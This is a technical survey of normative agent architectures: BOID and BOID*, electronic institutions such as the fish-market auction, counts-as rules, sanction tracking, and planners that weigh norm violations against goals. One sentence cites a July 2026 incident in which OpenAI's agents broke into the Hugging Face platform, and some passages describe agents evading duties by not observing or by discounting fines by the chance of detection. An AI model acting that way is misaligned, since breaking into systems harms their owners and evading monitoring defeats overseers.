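Another component ranks the extensions and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner finds no feasible plan, it receives the next best. The chosen extension supplies the intentions for the next round. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to rank extensions, such as preferring those with more beliefs or desires, preferring those that overlap most with the others, or choosing at random. They say all of these have drawbacks but the agent has to choose something, and they leave the question to later research. In Al's case, nothing in the rules represents the damage to his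 reputation, so the designer would have to add it to the ranking.

BOID's rules also cannot express the example exactly. The norm concerns what Al intends, but the rules contain only plain propositions, so the version above replaces "does not intend to do the task" with "does not do the task". The 2005 paper acknowledges that such rules cannot express attitudes about attitudes, as in "you are obliged not to desire to smoke", and suggests adding operators for belief, obligation, intention and desire to the language.

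### The Prolog prototype

The 2001 evidence for BOID consists of small examples. Broersen and colleagues wrote a Prolog prototype and encoded the examples in it to test whether the different types of agent behaved as expected. One version of the prototype builds a single extension, and another approximates the design with several extensions. This second version takes an order such as BIDO, breaks ties within a component by the order in which the rules are written, and can backtrack over these choices to find alternatives.

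The prototype does not allow "or" in the conclusion of a rule. Broersen and colleagues suggest replacing such a rule with two rules, one for each alternative, but this can change its meaning. A duty to repair or replace a damaged book would become two duties, one to repair it and one to replace it, and the agent would adopt both unless something made them incompatible.

The 2001 BOID paper reports no speed measurements and no trials in a changing environment. It also notes that many existing rule-based systems could run the single-extension version. BOID would then guide designers in grouping their rules and choosing priorities.

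### Jones intends to stay at home

Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, returns to the architecture after almost twenty years and runs it on the Chisholm set. The facts of the story become an intention, which gives four rules:

- Obligation: h.
- Obligation: if h, then t.
- Obligation: if ¬h, then ¬t.
- Intention: ¬h.

If intentions come before obligations, the program adds ¬h and then ¬t, so Jones stays at home and does not tell his neighbours that he is coming. If obligations come first, it adds h and then t, and the intention cannot apply. If the two components have equal priority, it produces both {h, t} and {¬h, ¬t}. (Broersen's slides give the first of these as {¬h, t}. This is a misprint, because the rule for t requires h.)

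Broersen considers only {¬h, ¬t} correct, so the tie counts as a failure of BOID. Broersen thinks ranking the obligations against each other would not solve the problem. Accepting only {¬h, ¬t} makes sense if Jones's intention is final. If he can still change his mind, {h, t} describes him giving up the intention and doing his duty. A stable agent never considers that possibility, so it can escape a duty by deciding to neglect it, as people can under Carmo and Jones's actual obligations.

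If ¬h is an observed fact, the only remaining extension is {¬h, ¬t}, whatever the priorities. This is the right advice, and it avoids both a contradiction and an absurd duty to help unannounced. But the output omits the duty to help, even though the 2001 paper describes a conflict between a belief and an obligation as a violation. Someone who never had that duty would get the same output from the same fact and the same rule about keeping quiet. To record the violation, the program would need a separate check for obligations whose conditions hold in the extension but whose conclusions the extension contradicts.

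BOID's rules have no operator for permission, so a designer cannot record that the owner of a file has allowed access. The 2005 paper compares BOID with the deontic action programs that Eiter and colleagues published in 1999, whose rules can mark an action as obligatory, permitted, forbidden or waived. Unlike BOID, those programs cannot specify what an agent should do after a violation, because their solutions always obey every norm.

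### The cost of a greedy order

Another example in Broersen's slides, adapted from Jörg Hansen, concerns a party. The agent puts intentions before obligations and obligations before desires, and has these rules:

- Intention: go to the party.
- Desire: if you go to the party, drive.
- Intention: if you drive, do not drink.
- Obligation: if you go to the party, drink with your friends.

The program first adds "party". The intention not to drink does not apply yet, because the set does not contain "drive". The obligation then adds "drink", and the desire adds "drive". The intention's condition now holds, but its conclusion contradicts "drink", so it cannot apply. The agent drinks and drives, although its intention not to drink when driving had a higher priority than the obligation and the desire that led to this result.

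Broersen calls this approach greedy because the program always applies the best rule available at each step. This greediness also makes the procedure violate the cardinal's order in Horty's puzzle about the heating and the window. A person who intends to drink might reason backwards from that intention and leave the car at home, but BOID applies its rules only forwards. Broersen is unsure whether the result is wrong and mentions other methods of calculating extensions. The result would be unacceptable in an agent that controls a car. Comparing whole extensions does not help, because these priorities produce only one.

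The basic calculation also cannot reason by cases. Suppose you are obliged to get up early if tomorrow is a workday and want to get up early if it is not. If you don't know which it is, neither rule applies, although you have a reason to get up early either way. According to the 2005 paper, programmers seldom implement such reasoning because generating the cases is too complex.

### Planning after the conflicts

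One of Broersen's more general criticisms of the architecture's design is that the planner comes after conflict resolution. If an agent has no way to make a proposition true, there seems to be little point in letting that proposition compete with others. An obligation the agent cannot fulfil might defeat a desire it could have satisfied.

In the 2001 design, planning affects the choice of extension only at the end, when the planner rejects one and requests the next. Thomason had argued for connecting planning more closely with beliefs and desires. Someone planning a long vacation lists places to visit, works out a route, finds that it costs too much and takes too long, and drops some of the places. They discover which desires to give up only by planning. Thomason's system therefore combined beliefs and desires with planning from the outset, whereas BOID left planning to a separate component.

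*Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2004) partly closed the gap with a programming language for agents that deliberate about conflicts among plans as well as attitudes. The language has separate operations for observing, generating sets of goals, selecting goals, planning and acting. In 2020 Broersen still regarded the problem as open. One proposal in the slides is to give each proposition a level showing how far the agent controls it. Broersen adds that BOID has never fitted well with logics of action such as stit logic.

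### Direction of fit

The other criticism is that BOID treats beliefs and obligations as rules of the same kind. Philosophers, following Elizabeth Anscombe, distinguish attitudes by their direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, so if you believe that the door is locked and find it open, you should change the belief. For obligations, desires and intentions, the world should fit the attitude, so if you ought to lock the door and find it open, you should lock it.

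The 2005 paper accounts for part of this difference by treating each component as an input/output operation and allowing beliefs, but not desires or obligations, to include their input. An agent that observes rain should believe it is raining, but need not desire rain. Likewise, you can want to go to the dentist and believe it will hurt without wanting the pain. But BOID collects the outputs of all the components in one extension, which does not record which component produced each proposition.

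Broersen uses two versions of the dentist example to show why this matters. In the first, I intend to go to the dentist and believe that going will hurt. The extension contains the visit and the pain, and I can reasonably believe that I will be in pain. In the second, I merely want to go, to see the Tesla the dentist has bought. The extension is the same, but I have not decided to go, so I have no reason to believe that I will be in pain.

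Two examples in which conflicting rules share a conclusion also illustrate the point. In the first, one group of economists predicts inflation and another predicts deflation. Both cannot happen, but either would probably lead to a downturn. BOID produces one extension for each prediction, and both contain the downturn. Yet concluding that there will be a downturn does not seem justified, because each group's prediction is a reason to doubt the other's. Now suppose that I want to study in Amsterdam and also want to study in Utrecht, but cannot do both, and would find it difficult to get a house in either city. These rules have the same structure, but the conclusion that I would have difficulty getting a house does seem justified, because wanting to study in Utrecht is no evidence against wanting to study in Amsterdam. A cautious reasoner accepts whatever all the extensions contain, so it would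 accept the shared conclusion in both examples.

### BOID* and reasoning from purposes

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) respond to both criticisms with BOID*, a new version of the architecture. It adds abductive rules, which lead from a result to a means of achieving it or a condition it requires. An ordinary rule has the form "if a, then b", while an abductive rule has the form "in order to achieve a, do b". In BOID*, obligations and desires are always abductive. Beliefs and intentions can take either form, and an abductive belief states what an action requires, as in "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available".

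The program first generates goals and then deliberates. It generates goals by starting from the observations and applying only ordinary belief and intention rules, so desires and obligations can no longer create beliefs. It deliberates by starting from a purpose that needs no further reason and following the abductive rules back to actions and their preconditions. It discards chains that depend on something the agent firmly believes to be false. The highest-priority chains that remain determine which intentions the agent adopts, drops or overrides, and the revised intentions feed into the next round of generating goals.

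Suppose an agent wants dinner, would buy pasta to have dinner, and would go to the supermarket to buy pasta. It deliberates backward from dinner to the supermarket, then adopts three ordinary intentions: to go to the supermarket, to buy pasta if it goes there, and to have dinner if it buys pasta. In the next round, these intentions add going to the supermarket, buying pasta and having dinner to its goals. The chain is already a simple plan, so some planning now takes place before the agent commits.

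The decaf example also gives the correct result. The agent wants decaf and believes this requires decaf to be available, so it intends to have decaf if it is available. While it has no information about the coffee, the condition does not hold and nothing follows. If it firmly believes there is no decaf, it intends not to have any.

One example, adapted from Horty, concerns a moral conflict. An agent is on its way to meet a friend for lunch, as promised, when it sees a drowning child. In the original BOID, the designer would give the rule about helping a higher priority than the rule about lunch, with no explanation for the difference. In BOID*, the agent ought to meet the friend in order not to break promises, and ought to help the child in order to save a life. The priority ordering applies to these two purposes. After deliberation, the agent intends to help if a child is drowning, and the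 earlier intention to meet the friend drops to priority zero.

The new version can therefore cite a value as the reason for its choice. But a designer still has to rank saving lives above keeping promises, and where such rankings should come from is a separate question. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace the numbers with further rules about when one attitude matters more than another.

Pandžić and colleagues give no example of a duty that arises from a violation, and BOID* makes such duties harder to write. "If you have broken a promise, apologise" starts from a fact, but every obligation in BOID* has to start from a purpose. One could write "in order to make amends, apologise" and add a belief that an apology requires a broken promise. Under the rules for forming intentions, the agent would then intend to apologise if it had broken one. Pandžić and colleagues report no implementation,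 so it is unknown whether this works for a large set of norms.

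## Norms defined and enforced by institutions, from the 1990s

A BOID agent follows norms only because its programmer wrote them in and ranked them. The operator of an online market cannot count on this, because other people write the trading agents to serve their own owners. In the 1990s, researchers in Barcelona, including Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and later Marc Esteva, began to put the norms into the agents' shared environment. They called this environment an electronic institution, after the economist Douglass North's description of institutions as the rules of the game in a society.

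### The fish market

Their early example copies the auctions at which fishing ports sell the day's catch. Rodríguez-Aguilar, Martín and colleagues, in *Competitive Scenarios for Heterogeneous Trading Agents*, describe it as several scenes that run side by side. Sellers register their fish in one scene, buyers register in another, and the auction takes place in a third. Buyers collect their fish in a fourth scene, and sellers collect their money in a fifth. The auctioneer calls falling prices for each box until someone bids or the price reaches the seller's minimum.

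Traders can reach the market only through software called a remote control, which gives each trader a permanent identity and determines which messages the trader can send and when. A buyer's program can send three messages: a request to enter, a bid and a notice that it is leaving. A bid contains no price, because it always accepts the price the auctioneer has just called. A buyer therefore cannot make a lower offer, call prices in the auctioneer's place or bid before registering. The software regiments these rules, since no message exists that would break them.

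Other rules can be broken. Buyers pay from a credit line, but the software lets them bid more than they have. It then fines them, restarts the round at a higher price, and expels anyone who cannot pay the fine. In one tournament, the fine was a quarter of the bid, and the round restarted at a price a quarter above it. If a buyer with 1,500 pesetas of credit bid 2,000, the fine would be 500 and the round would restart at 2,500. A buyer with only 400 pesetas would be expelled. The program checks the buyer's credit before it completes a sale, so the designers could have made it ignore such bids. They chose a penalty instead, as in the human market they were imitating.

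Sierra, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Engineering Multi-agent Systems as Electronic Institutions*, describe MASFIT, which used the approach to connect software buyers to working auction houses, where the price fell four times a second. A company could bid in several ports at once without sending a representative to each. The software buyers had the same information and chances to bid as the people in the room.

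### Roles, scenes and governors

*An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, by Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, describes the general model in four parts. The first is a shared vocabulary that lists the roles and the kinds of message agents may exchange. The second is the set of scenes. Each scene has a protocol, drawn as a graph whose nodes are stages of the conversation and whose arrows are the messages or timeouts that connect them. The third part links the scenes and determines which roles can move between them. The fourth is a set of normative rules, which oblige an agent to send certain messages later because of messages already sent. For example, a rule could require a buyer who has won a lot at auction to confirm payment in the settlement scene.

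Some roles, such as auctioneer, are open only to the institution's own agents. Each participant has a governor, a program that passes on the participant's messages if they fit the protocol and rejects them otherwise. In a test of a commodities market, a buyer called BIGWire tried to order 0 units at 18 euros. The program in charge of the scene found the order invalid, and the governor reported the failure to BIGWire.

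The designer draws the institution in an editor called ISLANDER, which checks the design before any agent enters. It verifies, for instance, that agents can always reach the exit and that an agent obliged to send a message can reach the scene where it must send it. A second program, AMELI, then runs the institution. AMELI can run any design made in ISLANDER, so changing the rules means loading a new file.

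### How a raised hand becomes a bid

In an auction with a human auctioneer, buyers bid by raising a hand, a movement that counts as a bid only because the auction's rules make it one. The philosopher John Searle called such rules constitutive and gave them the form "X counts as Y in context C". Constitutive rules make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do, whereas rules about table manners only regulate eating, which people would do anyway.

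Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalized counts-as rules in a logic in 1996. If Eᵢ A means "agent i brings it about that A", then Eᵢ A ⇒ₛ Eᵢ B means that in institution s, bringing about A counts as bringing about B when i does it. Such a formula expresses an institutional power, a capacity to change institutional facts by acting. For example, a priest, unlike a guest, can marry a couple by saying certain words.

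The programming language eFLINT distinguishes physical actions from institutional ones. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) illustrates this with an auction in which David offers a watch at a minimum price of 100, with increments of 20. Raising a hand, a physical action, counts as placing a bid, an institutional one, if the person is a registered bidder and an object is on display. If Bob waves to a friend before the watch goes on display, he places no bid. Once it is on display, Alice, Bob, Alice, Chloe and Bob raise their hands in turn, bidding 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180. When David closes the bidding, Bob acquires a duty to pay him 180. (The article's text gives 140, but its code gives 180.)

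Obligations and permissions alone do not describe an auction well. They can express that Bob may raise his hand and that he ought to pay, but not that he has made a bid. The rule "whoever raises a hand, and sees nobody else raise one before the close, ought to pay" covers the possible debt without mentioning bids, but it leaves out that a bid also displaces the previous highest bid and sets a floor for the next. If people can bid by hand, by telephone or by mouse click, a code without the concept of a bid needs nine rules to attach these three consequences to each of the three acts. With the concept, it needs three rules about what counts as a bid and three about what follows from one. A fourth way of bidding would then take one new rule instead of three.

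Boella and van der Torre, in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, make the same point with an example about land. A legal system can forbid people to enter fenced fields, or it can have one rule that a fenced field counts as property and another that forbids trespassing on property. Both systems classify the same acts as violations, so counts-as rules are dispensable for that purpose. But the systems differ in how they can be changed. To let people enter fenced fields beside a river, the first system needs a permission as an exception to its prohibition. The second can declare that a field by a river is not property, which would also free its holder from, say, a property tax. If the legislators want to keep the tax, they can leave the field as property and permit people to cross it.

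Boella and van der Torre represent counts-as rules in a version of input/output logic that keeps facts out of the output. Their earlier model implied that everything counts as itself, so a fence would count as a fence. They reject this because counts-as rules relate physical facts, such as a fence, to legal categories, such as property. A related paper, *A Logical Architecture of a Normative System*, combines separate logics for counts-as rules, obligations and permissions into a larger one.

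### Power, permission and ability

A power is also different from a permission. An auctioneer may be forbidden to close the bidding in the first minute, yet a sale closed after thirty seconds may be valid. Someone in the audience may be free to shout "Sold!", but nobody has to pay as a result. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich (2023), in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, observe that software generally treats the two as the same. For example, a computer won't delete a file if you don't have permission to delete it.

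A programmer can easily make the mistake of denying an agent permission for an action but not the power to perform it, as the eFLINT auction example shows. In eFLINT, an institutional action performed without permission is a violation but still has its effects. As the example is written, Chloe could close the bidding in David's place, and the program would report a violation but still give Bob a duty to pay. To deny Chloe the power as well, the programmer has to attach a condition to the effect of the action.

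Marino, Sileno and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability*, add a third notion, ability, meaning what an agent can physically do at a given moment. Their example is loosely based on a dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection. An owner leaves goods with a broker, who has the power to sell them and, once the owner gives the instruction, a duty to do so. If the broker goes bankrupt, the power to sell lapses and a creditor gains the power to seize the goods. The three notions can then come apart in several ways:

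- The broker sells the goods but keeps the power to sell them, although there is nothing left to sell.
- The broker goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell, but still has the goods and can hand them to a customer.
- The creditor seizes the goods, and the broker still has a duty to sell them.

ISLANDER's check that an agent can reach the right scene would miss the last problem, because the broker can reach the marketplace but has nothing to sell. Marino and colleagues model the physical process as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions consume and produce tokens. Selling consumes the token for the goods. A program can then list every state the process can reach and find those in which an agent still has a power or duty but can no longer exercise or fulfil it.

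Marino and colleagues also prove that removing a mismatch without granting anyone anything new requires changing the rules if the mismatch is an outdated duty or power, and changing the process itself if it is an ability without a matching power. In their model, the rules only record powers and duties, so rewriting them never changes which actions are physically possible. For example, a better-written contract will not stop a bankrupt broker who has a key to the warehouse from getting in. As a case of ability exceeding authority, they cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. Their model does not settle whether a sale by the bankrupt broker would transfer ownership.

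### One obligation from start to finish

Where violations are possible, the institution has to keep track of each obligation. NPL, a language mainly used for norms at the level of an organisation, does this with a program that compares the norms with the current facts as the system runs. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, extend it with separate rules for sanctions. Their example has two agents, Alice and Bob, and abstract facts, which we can read as a pressure reading and a valve. Alice's norm has these parts:

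| Part | What it does | Alice's norm |
|---|---|---|
| Activation condition | brings the obligation into force | the pressure is above 5 |
| Target | states what the agent must achieve | the valve is closed |
| Deadline | sets the time limit | 3 seconds |
| Maintenance condition | ends the obligation early if it stops being true | always true |
| Sanction rule | applies if the agent misses the deadline | a fine, unless Alice has an emergency |

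The obligation starts as active and ends in one of three states. It becomes fulfilled if the target becomes true before the deadline, unfulfilled if the deadline comes first, and inactive if the maintenance condition fails. An inactive obligation has expired without being met or broken. Alice's obligation cannot expire this way, but if its maintenance condition were "the machine is running", switching off the machine would make it inactive.

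Suppose the pressure reaches 20. This activates the norm, and Alice has three seconds to close the valve. She doesn't, so the obligation becomes unfulfilled and the program checks the sanction rule. There is no record of an emergency, so it adds the fact that Alice owes a fine of 20. This fact activates a second norm, which obliges Bob to collect the fine multiplied by a surcharge of 10, or 200, from Alice within two seconds. If he fails, another sanction rule requires his removal from the system.

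Unlike constrained input/output logic, the program keeps the broken obligation on record, and the duty to respond falls on Bob. But "unfulfilled" is a final state, so the obligation stays unfulfilled even if Alice closes the valve in the fourth second. If she leaves it open, nothing in the example still requires her to close it. A designer who cares more about the valve than the fine needs to add a norm that requires her to close it after the violation.

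Keeping sanctions in separate rules lets the response to a violation depend on the circumstances. If an emergency were on record, Alice would still have violated the norm, but nobody would fine her. In N-2APL, an older language that Yan and colleagues discuss, the sanction is instead part of the norm.

The last sanction also needs an enforcer. Neither norm in the example obliges anybody to remove Bob, so the order for his removal is only an entry in the database. A third norm could assign the job to Carol, but then Carol would need supervision too. The chain has to end with an agent the designer trusts or with a sanction the software carries out automatically, as the fish market does when it deducts a fine from a buyer's credit.

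### Who does the enforcing

Yan and colleagues distinguish three ways to enforce norms: a single authority can do it, some of the agents can police the others, or each agent can police itself. They favour giving agents a larger part in enforcement, because a central authority becomes impractical in a large, widely distributed system.

The steps come from an earlier model of sanctioning. An agent detects an action that a norm covers, judges whether it was a violation, and decides on a sanction based on the norms and past cases. It or another agent applies the sanction. Someone then monitors whether the offender's behaviour improves, and changes the norms or sanctions if it does not. The fish market lacks the last two steps, and its fine stays at a quarter of the price however often buyers overbid.

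*Institutional AI* (2026) bases its governance framework for AI agents partly on electronic institutions, including the way AMELI mediates every interaction and applies sanctions for violations.

### The normative system as an agent

Boella and van der Torre treat the whole normative system as another agent, with obligations as its goals and counts-as rules as its beliefs. The obligation not to trespass, for example, consists of the goals that nobody enters the property, that anyone who does is treated as a violator, and that violators are punished.

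This lets the other agents predict sanctions. Someone who wants to take a short cut across a fenced field can reason about the normative system as a chess player reasons about an opponent, predicting whether it will classify the field as property, treat the short cut as a violation and impose a sanction. An agent that can already predict other agents from their goals and beliefs needs no separate method for norms. The model also distinguishes entering the field from being treated as a trespasser, so it allows for violations that have no consequences.

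The comparison with an agent has limits, some of which Boella and van der Torre point out. An agent's beliefs and goals are usually private, so others have to infer them from its behaviour, whereas norms have to be public to have any effect. The normative agent also exists only because the members of the system collectively accept it, and it has its goals because they delegated them to it. Enforcement by the members adds another difficulty. In the valve example, Alice would have to predict what Bob will do, and Bob may have his own reasons to let her off.

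### Norms outside and inside the agent

According to Arcos and colleagues, an agent only has to be able to open a channel to its governor to take part in an electronic institution. The institution needs no information about the agent's beliefs or goals. An agent that doesn't know a regimented rule will find out when its governor rejects a message, but if the rule carries a fine, the agent may have to pay it.

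An agent with internal norms needs the rules, an accurate view of the facts and some way to rank the norms against its other aims. Everyone else has to trust that its programmer handled these properly, since they cannot inspect its priorities. Stable social BOID agents put their intentions before their obligations, so Yan and colleagues are not quite right to count social BOID agents as regimented on the grounds that they always fulfil their obligations.

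The work of monitoring also falls on different parties. AMELI's operator has to run a governor for every participant and a manager for every scene and every transition between scenes. When agents police each other, they take on this work themselves. In the example, Bob has to spend time collecting Alice's fine and risks expulsion if he is slow, but he gets nothing for it. An agent that enforces norms on itself needs no outside monitor but has to do the checking as part of its own reasoning.

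Every message in an electronic institution passes through the governors, so the operator has a complete record of what the participants have said to each other there. But the model covers only messages. A seller who delivers nine kilos of hake instead of ten has broken no protocol, and if two buyers agree by telephone not to bid against each other, their agreement does not appear in the auction's log. NPL can cover other events if something reports them. If the valve's sensor fails, Alice may be fined even though she closed the valve in time, or avoid a fine after leaving it open.

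An agent with its own norms can comply even when nobody is watching. In the planning method of Shams and colleagues, each norm has a deadline and a cost for breaking it, and the agent counts the full cost whether or not anyone would notice. An agent that considers only the fines discounts them by the chance of being caught, so if the monitor detects one violation in ten, a fine of 200 costs it 20 on average.

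Fines and expulsion also work only if the offender is still there to suffer them. The fish market's remote control gives each trader a permanent identity, but the owner of an expelled program may be able to register a copy under a new name. Gurney argues in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) that familiar economic institutions suit agents who each persist as one person, which engineered agents need not do. Gurney simulates three ways for an institution to handle the copying of an agent's skills. It can treat the copy as a new, independent supplier, treat it as extra capacity under a licence that creates no new participant, or split the original's position among successors that inherit only some of its obligations. If Alice were copied before paying her fine, the institution would need a rule for which Alice owes the 200.

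## Planners that weigh norms against goals, from the 2000s

An agent with norms of its own still has to turn them into a plan. It cannot judge each step in isolation, because violating a norm now may bring a benefit only later in the plan. BOID settles conflicts by priority before its planner starts. From the mid-2000s, other researchers let norms influence the choice of plan itself, first by sorting plans that a programmer had already written and then by generating new ones.

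### Choosing from a library of plans

A BDI agent takes its plans from a library, so one way to make it comply with norms is to ignore anything in the library that would break one. NoA, a language and agent architecture that Kollingbaum presented in 2005, does this by filtering out every action that violates a norm the agent has adopted, according to Yan and colleagues. Shams and colleagues write that NoA agents always comply because they have no goals or values of their own that could conflict with a norm. A later extension labels actions that violate a norm instead of removing them, and the agent decides whether to perform them.

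N-2APL, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan published in 2012, is a programming language for agents that have their own goals. Its norms come with deadlines and sanctions, which the agent uses to decide which plans to carry out and in what order. For example, an agent that faces a large fine for missing a deadline can put the required task ahead of its own errand. It can also suppress a plan that would violate a prohibition. But it carries out its plans one at a time and cannot interleave their steps. Its norms also have no triggering conditions, as Shams and colleagues point out, so the language cannot directly express "if you break a promise, apologise".

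### Counting violations in a flood

Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues argue in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that removing whole plans restricts an agent more than its norms require. For example, a plan for evacuating people may break a norm only if the destination is unsafe. In their architecture, ν-BDI, a norm has one condition that activates it and another that ends it. It can also limit the values that an action may take, such as the areas from which emergency workers may come. The agent annotates the steps of each plan with these limits, then simulates the plan and counts the norms it would fulfil and violate.

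The example is a flood in area 1 of a district with five numbered areas. The library contains a three-step plan: close off area 1, evacuate its residents to another area, and send in emergency workers from a different one. Closing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the workers to come from area 2, 3 or 4. The plan also requires the residents' destination to have a lower number than the workers' starting point, which leaves six possible versions of the plan. Each version gains a point for every norm it fulfils and loses a point for every norm it violates.

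| Residents go to | Workers come from | Evacuation norm | Deployment norm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent chooses the fourth version, the only one that complies with both norms. Filtering would give the same result. But if area 4 became unavailable, filtering would leave the agent with no plan, while with ν-BDI it would still have two versions with one violation each.

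Those two versions would tie at 0, although one sends residents into danger and the other only brings workers from too far away. In general, a plan's utility is the value of its goals, plus a fixed amount for each norm fulfilled, minus a fixed amount for each norm violated, so all violations count equally. Rewarding fulfilment also gives the agent a reason to take on duties, since a plan that triggers an obligation and meets it scores higher than a plan with equally valuable goals that triggers none.

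The example also has a flaw that the scores don't show. The only emergency worker on record, Lee, is in area 3, so the winning plan sends nobody. The agent counts an obligation to act as fulfilled if the action appears in the plan, even when that action has no effect.

Meneguzzi and colleagues built their method into a working agent and tested it on a hypothetical evacuation. They conclude from these tests and an analysis of the algorithms that the computation needed to reason about norms stays within reasonable bounds. The agent simulates only plans from its library, so it avoids the much larger search that generating a plan requires.

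### Answer set programming

A plan library limits an agent to the plans its programmer foresaw. Many norm-aware planners that generate their own plans use answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a program called a solver finds them.

An ordinary ASP rule might be that a road is open if it is on the map and the program has no evidence that it is blocked. As with defeasible rules, a new fact can remove a conclusion. A choice rule leaves open, for example, whether the agent starts a given action at a given time. A constraint discards solutions, such as those where the agent builds a shelter on land it has not secured. An answer set is a set of statements that satisfies all the rules and contains only what the rules support. In a planning program, each answer set describes one plan and its results.

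The programmer can encode a norm in two ways. The first, called regimentation, uses a constraint to discard every plan that contains a forbidden action. The second uses an ordinary rule to add the statement "the agent has violated this norm" to the answer set. The solver then keeps the plan and can compare it with others.

### Goals gained minus norms broken

The planner of Shams and colleagues takes the second approach. It represents a norm as a list of five items: an operator (obligation or prohibition), a triggering action, a target action, a deadline and a cost. One norm in their main example is

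⟨prohibition, detect shock, build shelter, 3, 5⟩.

For 3 units of time after detecting an earthquake shock, the agent must not start building a shelter, and a violation carries a penalty of 5. The countdown starts when the triggering action ends, and each new detection starts its own ban, which the agent can violate separately. An obligation requires the agent to start the target action before the deadline. The designer can also require the agent to finish the action by then, which makes sense for a duty to block a road.

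The utility of a plan π is

Utility(π) = (sum of the values of the goals it achieves) − (sum of the costs of the norms it violates).

Unlike in ν-BDI, each norm has its own penalty for violation, and compliance adds no utility. A sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it achieves at least one goal. The solver looks for the plan with the highest utility, even if it violates some norms.

In the example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and requires medics, water and medicine at the same time. Setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18 and requires a secured area with a shelter. Besides the ban on building, there is an obligation to start shutting off the water within 2 units of detecting poison in it, and violating this costs 10. Shams and colleagues compare three plans:

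| Plan | Goals achieved | Violations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hospital | none | 25 |
| 2 | hospital and camp | building ban, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| 3 | hospital and camp | none | 25 + 18 = 43 |

Plan 2 is better than plan 1 because the value of the camp outweighs the two violations. The agent should still choose plan 3, which achieves both goals without violating any norms.

The difference between plans 2 and 3 comes from timing. The program's clock runs from 0 to 13, and the camp takes exactly that long: 1 unit to detect a shock, 5 to evacuate the area, 3 to secure it and 4 to build. Building therefore has to start at 9, after the ban from the first detection has expired at 4. The agent can break the ban twice only by checking for shocks again at 7 and at 8. Plan 3 complies because the agent does not make these extra checks. In this model, detection is an action the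 agent can omit, so it can avoid a duty by not looking. To prevent this, a designer could treat shocks and poison as events that happen to the agent, or add a norm that requires it to check.

(The written specification also forbids building while a shock is on record. This would make the camp impossible, because evacuation requires a recorded shock and no action erases the record. The program omits the condition.)

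If aftershocks arrived just before 9 whatever the agent did, its best choice would be to break the building ban. Building the camp still raises the total from 25 to 33 with two unavoidable violations, and to 28 with three. With four, the total would fall to 23, so the agent would give up the camp.

The water norm gives a more troubling result when the agent tests the water and finds poison before it has any medicine. If it shuts off the water in time, the hospital can never open, because the model has no action for turning the water back on. The agent therefore loses 25 points by obeying the norm and only 10 by violating it, so it keeps the poisoned water running. A penalty above 25 would prevent this, but the designer would have to raise it again whenever the agent acquired a more valuable goal that depended on the water.

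Shams and colleagues prove that the program's answer sets correspond exactly to the possible plans, and they describe the implementation as a proof of concept. Their norms cannot express permissions or exceptions, and can be triggered only by actions, not by violations. An earlier planner by Panagiotidi and colleagues did allow "repair norms", which are triggered by violations, as Meneguzzi and colleagues report, but it checked the agent's norms after every action, so planning took a lot of computation.

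### Traffic rules with penalties

Gelfond and Lobo introduced the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which has built-in support for exceptions, in 2008. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025), Tummala and Inclezan extend AOPL with penalties and use answer set programming (ASP) to find the best plan.

An AOPL policy consists of rules that permit, forbid or require an action under given conditions. A strict rule applies whenever its condition holds. A defeasible rule, marked "normally", gives way to a strict rule with the opposite conclusion, or to another defeasible rule that the policy ranks above it. In the traffic example, one rule normally permits a car to drive through a green light and another normally forbids it to exceed the speed limit by more than 5 mph. The policy ranks the second above the first, so a green light does not permit speeding. Strict and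 defeasible rules differ only in whether they allow exceptions, and an agent can violate either kind while it applies.

In 2023, Harders and Inclezan had defined three modes for agents with AOPL policies:

- A safe agent never breaks a rule. It maximises the share of its actions that a rule expressly permits, and then prefers shorter plans.
- A normal agent also never breaks a rule, but it looks for the shortest plan first and considers express permission second.
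- A risky agent takes the shortest plan and ignores the policy.

In safe mode, the agent prefers an action that a rule allows to one that no rule mentions, which gives strong permission a practical use. The risky mode is for emergencies, when every plan that achieves the goal may break some rule. The risky mode's weakness is that it treats all violations alike.

Tummala and Inclezan give the example of a self-driving car that has to get from location 6 to location 1 on a small street grid. It has at least three plans, each with four moves. In the first, it drives past pedestrians who are crossing, and possibly through a red light. In the second, it enters a street marked "Do not enter" and later drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45. The third follows the same route as the second but keeps to 45 on the last stretch. A risky agent has no reason to prefer one over another, because all three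 have the same length.

The extended language attaches penalties of 1 to 3 points to the rules. The penalty for speeding rises with the car's speed, reaching 3 points at 20 mph or more over the limit, and entering the forbidden street adds 3 points. The last stretch therefore adds 3 points to the second plan and none to the third, so the third is better. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties, whereas the older program counted it as one violation.

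The length of a plan is also a poor measure of how long it takes, since a move at 5 mph counts the same as a move at 65. The new version gives each move a duration: 5 units above 55 mph, 10 units from 36 to 55, 15 units at lower speeds, and 2 units for a stop. In emergency mode, the agent minimises time first and penalties second, and in non-emergency mode it does the reverse. For a trip from location 6 to location 10, the emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 points. The non-emergency plan takes a different route, waits for a stopped school bus and arrives after 67 units with no points. (By the listed durations, driving the emergency route at top speed throughout would take only 20 units, so either the example relies on an unstated limit or its plan is not the fastest.)

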